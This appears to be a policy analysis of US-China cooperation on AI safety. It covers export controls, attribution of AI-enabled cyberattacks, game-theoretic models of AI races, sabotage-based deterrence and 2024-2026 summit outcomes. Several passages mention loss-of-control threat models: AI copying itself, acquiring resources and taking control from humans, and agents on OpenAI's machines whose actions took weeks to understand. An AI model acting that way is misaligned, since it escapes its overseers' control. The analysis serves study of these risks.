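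Beijing is right that the controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, and they affect hospitals and universities as well as the army. Its claim that American worries about safety are a pretext is much less convincing. Amodei wanted American companies, including his own, to slow down too, and OpenAI cancelled a model launch at its own expense. Opinion in Beijing also varies. At a defence conference there in September, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the need for cooperation on AI was growing.

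China is also preparing export controls. On October 16 it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) explains that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft restricts the deployment of some models overseas but not remote access to them. Technology already made public through open-source releases is exempt. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

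One of the ministry's stated aims is to prevent misuse, which Washington also wants. But the exemption lets criminals keep using open-weight models already in circulation, and both countries' controls could obstruct safety work. A Chinese developer might need an export licence from Beijing before American testers could examine a restricted model on their own computers, and an American company might need one from Washington to show Chinese engineers how it secures its models.

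### Wars that nobody intends

Even governments that threaten each other have a common interest in not going to war by mistake. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues more broadly that the United States can have a security interest in safety without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. Bessent likewise said that the leaders' agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in major military decisions had nothing to do with competition.

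Officials have misread cyberattacks before. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into hundreds of American military computers. Some of the traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. Investigators traced the attacks to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them.

Skilled attackers also plant false clues. Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program that imitated North Korean code. AI could make this easier, since an agent can copy another group's habits and write in its language. Automated systems can also make mistakes when no one is trying to deceive them. In 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be false.

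### A blackout traced to China

Suppose a criminal gang breaks into an American power company through rented servers in China. It plans to demand a ransom, but its AI agents shut down more equipment than it intended, and a large city loses power. Nobody in the Chinese government knows about the attack. The table tracks what Washington would learn, using invented probabilities.

| What Washington learns | What it might infer | Chance that Beijing is responsible | What could change the inference |
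|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers have cut the power | A government or a gang did it | 20% | Evidence of how they got in, and when |
| The commands came from servers in China | Beijing ordered or allowed the attack | 33% | Records of who rented the servers and where they logged in from |
| The hackers used a Chinese AI tool and model | Very little, because anyone can download both | 33% | A program that only one known group uses |
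| Six hours have passed without a ransom demand | The attackers want damage, not money | 50% | A demand that the power company has not reported |
| The Chinese navy is exercising near Taiwan | The blackout is the first move of a war | 75% | Proof that China planned the exercise months ago |

The percentages come from multiplying odds. Washington begins with odds of one to four that Beijing is responsible. If Chinese state hackers would use servers in China 40% of the time and criminals 20% of the time, that clue doubles the odds. The silence about a ransom doubles them again, and the naval exercise triples them, to three to one. Each clue is accurate but weak, and together they point to the wrong culprit.

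A denial from Beijing would not be evidence either way, because Beijing would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. Records that the FBI could match against its own evidence would be much stronger evidence. Suppose Chinese police hand over login records showing that someone in a third country controlled the servers, and that such records are six times as likely if a gang is responsible as if Beijing is. The chance that Beijing is to blame then falls from 75% to 33%. If the gang also sends a demand and proves that it controls the equipment, and this too is more likely if a gang is responsible, by a factor of five, the chance falls to 9%.

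The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. American officials who remember Volt Typhoon might start at 50% instead of 20%. The same clues would then raise their estimate to 92%, and the login records would lower it only to 67%. Hacking American power companies would therefore make China more likely to be blamed for somebody else's attack. The United States runs the same risk if it breaks into Chinese infrastructure, because a gang could just as easily attack a Chinese city through American servers.

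However, a government that uses criminals as cover benefits from confusion about who was behind an attack. A guilty government could forge login records, or promise them to gain time, and an innocent one might withhold real records because they reveal how it monitors its own networks. The two governments therefore share an interest mainly in tracing attacks that neither ordered.

Even then, the information has to arrive in time. A direct line between the governments could carry a request for the login records within minutes, but Chinese police might need a day to get them from the company that rented out the servers. If the United States had an automated system that struck back at the source of an attack, the system could hit computers in China before anyone in Beijing had read the request.

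## When cooperation serves both sides

Two governments can face the same danger and fully understand it, and each can still do better by ignoring it. Whether cooperation is rational depends partly on how much each could achieve alone (premise 2) and partly on what each would gain by taking less care than its rival, which largely determines whether premise 3 holds.

### Weakest links and best shots

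Economists call safety from a shared threat a public good because it benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. They had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, just as the lowest stretch of a sea wall determines whether a town floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

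Suppose the United States puts in eight units of effort and China three. They get 11 units of safety if efforts add up, eight if only the larger effort counts (the best-shot rule), and three if only the smaller one counts (the weakest-link rule). Under the weakest-link rule, two more American units would add no safety.

Once both countries' models are good enough to help a terrorist engineer a pandemic, safeguards against this nearly follow the weakest-link rule, because the terrorist can use whichever model is less guarded. Loss of control nearly follows it too, since one careless laboratory might be enough to cause it. Neither country can protect itself alone from these threats, so premise 2 holds. A vaccine, or a fix for a flaw in widely used software, follows the best-shot rule. If one country produces and shares it, both are safer, so premise 2 fails.

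Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods more. A country that does too little towards a weakest-link good immediately makes itself less safe, and its neighbour's efforts cannot make up for it. With a best-shot good, each country is tempted to wait for the other to provide it. So countries should find it easier to cooperate on weakest-link threats, which are the ones for which premise 2 is strongest.

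But that assumes a country that takes less care only saves effort. In AI, it may also get ahead of its rival, which can reverse the conclusion.

### A game with assumed numbers

A simple two-player game, with assumed numbers, illustrates when cooperation serves both sides. The United States and China each choose to be careful or to race. The benefits of AI are worth 100 in total. The two sides split them evenly unless only one races, in which case it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each side loses D in a catastrophe, which has probability p0 if nobody races, p1 if one side does and p2 if both do. Each side's payoff is its share of the benefits minus its expected loss, the probability of catastrophe times D.

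Racing raises a side's share by 30, from 50 to 80 if its rival is careful and from 20 to 50 if its rival also races. A side therefore gains from racing against a careful rival if 30 > (p1 − p0)D, and from racing against a racing rival if 30 > (p2 − p1)D.

| | D = 500; risks of 2%, 6% and 10% | D = 1,000; risks of 2%, 8% and 10% | D = 1,000; risks of 2%, 4% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 40 each | 30 each | 30 each |
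| One races | Racer 50, other −10 | Racer 0, other −60 | Racer 40, other −20 |
| Both race | 0 each | −50 each | −50 each |
| Name of the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
| Main task for diplomats | Enforcement | Reassurance | Bargaining |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 10 more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 0, even though both judge the danger correctly. Each could have had 40, and the risk of catastrophe is five times as high as it needs to be. Promises would not prevent this, because each side would gain by breaking them, but a penalty of more than 10 for racing would. If a side that raced had only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

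In the assurance game, a side that trusts its rival to be careful has no reason to race, since racing alone would cut its payoff from 30 to zero. It races only if it fears that its rival will. With these payoffs, a side does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that its rival will be careful too. Diplomats would therefore need only to convince each side that the other will be careful, without changing either side's interests.

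In a game of chicken, most of the extra danger comes from the second racer. Each side wants to race while the other holds back, but would rather hold back than have both race. The risk is that each tries to convince the other that it will never give way. Diplomats would have to bargain over who holds back and what it gets in return. There is room for a deal because a lone racer gains only 10 compared with when both hold back, while its rival loses 50.

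The size of the disaster, D, also matters. With risks of 2%, 6% and 10%, neither side gains by racing once D exceeds 750, so they don't need an agreement. But the two governments may disagree about D. If Washington puts it at 1,000 and Beijing at 500, Washington will be careful and Beijing will race, for payoffs of −40 and 50 respectively. Matching China would lower the American payoff to −50. Washington would do better to persuade Beijing that the danger is larger than it thinks, though Beijing might suspect a trick.

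The gain from racing also varies by threat. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, reflects this by matching capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the assurance game. A country may give up a great deal by slowing its most advanced research, but it gives up very little by stopping its models from helping people make pathogens. If dropping those safeguards gained a country 2 instead of 30, and D were 1,000, even a rise of 0.3 percentage points in the risk would outweigh the gain. This is a good argument for starting with narrow cooperation, as Chan and Qi propose.

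### What the published models add

Researchers have published several formal models of an AI race since 2025. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from RAND, consider two countries trying to build AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. The winner gets A and the loser B, and both pay a cost c if either of them rushed. A cautious country has a probability x, below one half, of beating one that rushes. Rushing against a cautious rival pays if

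(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the left side of the inequality is greater than the shared cost, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, mutual caution and mutual rushing are both stable, as in the assurance game. With invented values of A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the left side is 12, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10 but not if it is 15.

This model cannot produce a game of chicken, because c is the same whether one country rushes or both do. That assumption is reasonable if the danger comes only from the first system completed, but not if two rushed projects are more likely to go wrong than one. Abraham and colleagues also study a race over many rounds, in which cooperation is easier if caution brings large benefits in the meantime and the breakthrough is probably far off. If the breakthrough may be close, the threat of future retaliation is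 a much weaker deterrent.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in which a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. It expresses the harm from a catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, and assumes that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing one. Suppose two enemies are evenly matched, are fairly sure what it takes to build superintelligence, and think the winner would take everything. The paper's formulas imply that each side will pause if the other does once C exceeds about 1.6, and will pause whatever the other does once C exceeds about 8.9. Between those values the countries are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

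This changes when one side is ahead. If the leader would win 73% of the time on equal terms, it will match a pause once C exceeds 0.4, but the side that is behind will do so only once C exceeds 2.8. China's behaviour with nuclear weapons fits this pattern. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* argues that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and that this is the closer parallel to AI.

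The model's assumptions favor a moratorium in one respect. A pause slows a country down, but the model assumes that somebody eventually builds a safe superintelligence, so two countries that pause lose none of the prize. Under a long ban, they might lose much of it. Two members of the team also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or slow down their technology development at any time, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. At levels in between, either outcome is possible,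 depending on what the firms expect of each other.

In all three models, mutual restraint becomes stable if the rivals fear a catastrophe enough. In the RAND model, though, mutual rushing also remains stable, no matter how much they fear it. The camps disagree about whether the United States and China should fear a catastrophe that much, and the models cannot show which camp is right.

### When information makes a race more dangerous

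Much of this later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in a race has a random capability between zero and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. If that team's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and lowering safety helps a team little.

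A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity and µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
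|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities is dangerous because teams can then tell when a race is close. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, up to a maximum of one. At full enmity, which is one, a leader ahead by 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3 and so a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If it took more precautions, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only when that capability is low.

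Lower enmity always reduces the danger, while more teams usually increase it. With five teams instead of two, the risks in the top row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. More knowledge also generally means more danger, but the bottom row is an exception. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, open information is safer than private information, though total ignorance is safer still. The United States and China could not return to ignorance, because anyone can test the models their companies release.

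In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls for "AI safety in parallel". As MacCarthy and Schonander explain it, each government would tell the other what dangers it sees, how it tests for them and what it does about them. Neither would make its own precautions depend on concessions from the other.

A column carried by Jewish World Review argues that trust is unrealistic but "mutual visibility" is achievable. It quotes Sheehan's warning that leaders will otherwise "understandably assume the worst" about each other. Published research offers some visibility into China. The column cites Concordia AI figures showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety grew by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But papers are weak evidence of what companies do with their own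 models.

Visible safety work would help most in an assurance game, where each side needs only moderate confidence in the other. In the prisoner's dilemma it would change little, since racing is the better choice even against a rival known to be careful. In chicken it could encourage racing, because a side does better to race when it is sure its rival will hold back. Sheehan's approach therefore suits precautions that each country would want to take anyway, or would take if it thought the other was doing the same.

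Safety information can also reveal capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence of a dangerous ability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning lets defenders prepare. But advanced projects find such dangers more often, so a competitor may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore withhold warnings more often. Rewards for reporting would produce more warnings, but could also make each one more likely to speed up the competitor. A confidential channel reduces the problem.

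Ding argues that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the risk on balance, because it would not otherwise accept the competitive disadvantage. Some evidence suggests that competitors react to news of this kind. OpenAI reported starting a special effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. There is no established link between Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos Preview and any competitor's actions.

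Secrecy can also be dangerous when rivals can react to each other. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so they can use information about their rivals only to decide how hard to race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can respond when its rival speeds up, and hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone notices. This second situation seems closer to that of the United States and China, whose governments constantly revise their policies.

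Even then, more openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and finds that firms with little trust in each other always race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Once detection is fast enough, an early stop becomes possible again. Partial transparency could therefore be worse than none, though this depends on both sides being unable to restart.

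### Gains compared with the rival's

The game so far assumes that each government cares only about its own payoff. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also worry about relative gains, because a partner that gains more today may use its advantage against them later. Grieco wrote a state's utility as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k measures how much it minds falling behind. The value of k depends on the relationship. It should be higher between military rivals than between allies.

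In the worked game, this concern multiplies the benefit of racing by 1 + 2k, because racing adds 30 to a side's own share and takes 30 from its rival's. The concern doesn't change the expected loss from the extra risk, since a catastrophe hurts both sides equally. In the assurance game, racing against a careful rival adds 60 to a side's expected loss. When k exceeds 0.5, the benefit of racing exceeds 60 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so two governments could race even if they agreed completely about the danger.

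*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result by subtracting a multiple of the rival's capability from a country's own security. In this model, each country cuts safety work to the minimum if it slows progress. This result follows partly from the assumption that relative capability matters more than safety.

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991 that concern about relative gains blocks cooperation mainly when there are only two states and they care intensely about the gap between them. With more states, falling behind one partner matters less. His argument gives little reason for optimism about AI, which is close to the two-state case because American and Chinese companies make nearly all the best models. By his reasoning, though, each government would find it easier to accept a deal that also benefited it in its relations with other countries.

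RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that many technologies for making AI safer can also make it more capable, so sharing them might help China compete. It contrasts them with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon without making it more powerful.

States may also enter talks to seek relative gains. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. Either government may say less if it thinks the other has come mainly to gather intelligence.

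### Keeping a lead over China

Those who prefer an American lead can find support in Armstrong's model. At full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.3 has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, but one ahead by 0.8 has only a 20% chance, because a larger lead lets it be more careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that the United States needed a healthy lead partly to have time for safety. The same year, a congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project.

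Racing to build superintelligence does not require China to keep its word, and it is not irrational for a government that puts survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which opposes a race, gives an example. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the United States. If Washington considers loss of control and Chinese domination equally bad, it will build the system, even though doing so endangers everyone.

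They object that the assumptions behind the race also make it extremely dangerous. A decisive advantage would have to come suddenly and overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming might attack first. Developers would also be most likely to lose control during a sudden leap in ability. And a superintelligence that could defeat a foreign army could let a few Americans seize power at home. If both governments understood this, each would prefer that nobody raced, and would race only if it expected the other to. In the example, Washington would have no reason to build the system if it were confident that China would not.

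Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint and 1 each for a mutual race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The conclusion depends heavily on how bad a race would be. Their argument applies mainly to a race for superintelligence. They treat keeping a general technological advantage, which the chip controls are meant to preserve, as a separate policy, and their argument against it is much weaker.

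A lead can also affect how the trailing side behaves. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the trailing country must fear catastrophe much more before it will pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect among players. If the pattern holds for states, a larger American lead could make American laboratories safer and Chinese ones less safe, which might be a poor trade for a weakest-link threat. A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for it, and commercial competition among American companies makes that harder.

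### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another strategy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. It might start by spying and covertly interfering with model training, then move on to cyberattacks on data centres or even missile strikes. Since each side knows the other can do this, neither should expect to win by racing. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

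In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat of sabotage could replace a treaty. Suppose successful sabotage would take away the extra 30 that a lone racer gains by racing. Racing would no longer be worthwhile if sabotage had more than a one-in-three chance of success. The two states would not have to trust each other, and no international body would have to impose penalties.

Critics doubt that the threat would work so neatly in practice. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that this kind of deterrence has an observability problem, because a state must judge how close its rival is before deciding whether to act. The incidents of 2026 give his argument some support. OpenAI took weeks to understand what agents on its own machines were doing. A foreign intelligence service would usually see less, so it might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

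Sabotage could also start the war it was supposed to prevent. Katzke and Futerman foresee the same attacks on data centres, but count them among the main dangers of a race, because a government might wrongly think it could keep an attack limited. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already have the means and the motive for sabotage, whether or not anyone makes it a doctrine. They therefore want governments to make the situation more stable, for example by clarifying how each would escalate and by building data centres far from cities. These steps would need some cooperation between the US and China.

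*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster however fast AI advances, partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This is a strategy that relies on neither winning nor threats, and the United States could do much of it without China's agreement. It would work best against threats such as hacking, where a country's own defences matter most, and less well against a pandemic or a runaway AI system that began abroad.

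## What the two governments have done and agreed

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI. They have signed no treaty on it, and each government publishes its own account of what they agreed.

### Geneva, Lima and Busan

President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only session took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the delegations as mismatched, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that China's science and industry ministries, its planning agency and its internet regulator took part in supporting roles, so the delegations may have differed more in who led them than in who attended. According to the article, Beijing wanted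 the talks to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

The White House said that in Geneva it had also raised China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said that it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither side could expect the other to concede these points there, and they held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

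The two leaders made more progress in Lima on November 16, 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to match it, so the Lima agreement changed China's public position more than that of the United States.

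The commitment in the Lima statement covers only the decision to fire nuclear weapons, though news reports sometimes describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country can still use AI in the satellites, radars and software its leaders use to determine whether an attack is under way, which is where a false alarm would probably start. The statement also gives neither country a way to check the other's compliance.

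President Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025, and agreed on a trade truce but reached no agreement on AI. China's summary of the meeting listed AI, telecoms fraud and infectious disease among several fields with good prospects for cooperation.

### Beijing, May 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, he told reporters that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026).

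Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would establish an AI safety protocol covering who gets to use the technology, according to the news outlet NOTUS. The protocol was reportedly meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. If so, it was the closest either government had come to the narrow cooperation Chan and Qi propose.

China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors, and neither government has published a protocol since.

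Specialists were cautious about the summit's results. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang calls the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step.

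The two governments gave the AI talks to their trade negotiators. Fudan University analysts think this was practical because the trade teams already meet often and have a stable channel, but they expect it to shift the talks towards export controls. Another weakness is that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt work on AI safety.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Bessent would lead the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI. The first exchange took place in New York on September 20, during the eighth round of trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Chinese accounts revealed little about it. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussions as candid, in-depth and constructive, which are stock terms in Chinese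 diplomacy. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesman called the exchange the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism but did not say what the two sides discussed.

The only known proposal came from the United States. Bessent said it had suggested a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

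Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On the morning of September 24, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic at their meeting but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, but Xi's public remarks do not support that. Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

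After the visit, each government published a list of results. The American one is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together. They match closely but not exactly:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
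| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept writing "AI". The different names are harmless as long as both governments mean the same technology, but they show that an American announcement of an agreement is weak evidence that Beijing sees it the same way. The difference over the date could matter more, because an October meeting would satisfy the American wording but not the Chinese.

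The incident channel is the firmest result of the year, because both governments announced it in nearly the same words. But they did not say which incidents would trigger an alert.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. Two days after the announcement, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

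### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said Washington wanted the dialogue to reduce dangers that both countries face and to keep either government from misreading the other, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them.

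Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful the same day. He said there had been conversations "at a technical level", that each side had heard the other's perspective, and that there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's report has him describing it in two ways. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and also that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Only the first version clearly covers a drone that picks its own target.

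The Chinese account does not confirm either version. In Xinhua's official summary, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is only Xi's view of what the countries should do, and it does not mention military decisions. The only new agreement in the summary is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

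Bessent could be right despite Beijing's silence, because Chinese summaries are selective. This one also left out chip controls and the trade truce, which both governments cared about. But Beijing did publish the Lima commitment, so it is willing to announce promises of this kind. Most likely, the leaders agreed on a general principle in conversation, and Bessent made it sound more definite than it was.

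Even if Beijing endorsed Bessent's wording, that would not settle how the understanding would work. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained this. A human could be "involved" by approving each strike, or by approving a whole campaign and letting the machines run it. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack on a power grid would count as a major military action.

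Reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" rely only on Trump's account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) cites an interview Trump gave NBC on the day of the meeting. He said that both leaders thought at least some minimal guardrails would be good, but that they had not discussed what these would be. The site's English quotations appear to be translations, so his exact words may differ. Xinhua's summary does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails". On the same day, Trump said that he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it.

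At a press conference back in Washington on November 20, Trump presented few results apart from a joint statement with Xi and President Putin of Russia (Ordoñez, 2026, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*).

It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. Neither Xinhua's summary of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a session of the dialogue. Officials may have met without announcing it, and Washington could argue that the technical conversations Rubio described satisfied its own deadline of "by November". But neither government has confirmed a meeting, so the exchange in New York is the only part of the dialogue on the public record.

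Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Rubio expects AI to come up there, but trade will probably come first because the truce expires on January 10. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes the consultant George Chen, who thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, partly to build trust. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, does not expect major progress in Miami.

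### China's record at home

China takes some AI risks very seriously, judging by what it has done at home rather than what it says at summits.

China's national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework covers ordinary problems, such as biased or unreliable answers, and officially recognizes extreme risks from both misuse and loss of control. It warns that AI could give people the knowledge to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that future systems might copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

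In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed commitments to test their models for dangers, set up safety teams and be more open about their work. Zhipu had already signed international commitments in Seoul that May. In February 2025, Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in dealings with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The association has no legal power to inspect companies' models.

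China's binding rules are stricter than anything in American federal law, but they mostly concern other dangers. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. To pass the tests under a 2024 standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of those it should not answer. Many of those questions are political, and a model that passes could still be good at hacking.

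The rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. If a Chinese laboratory had built a research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, these rules would not have covered it.

Published research gives a more favourable picture, since Chinese papers on frontier safety have been multiplying. Companies' disclosures about their own models are less impressive. When the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies on safety in July 2025, the five American ones scored between C+ and D, while DeepSeek and Zhipu both failed. The grades are now old and relied heavily on published documents. Chinese companies deal with their regulators mostly in private, so they may do more than outsiders can see.

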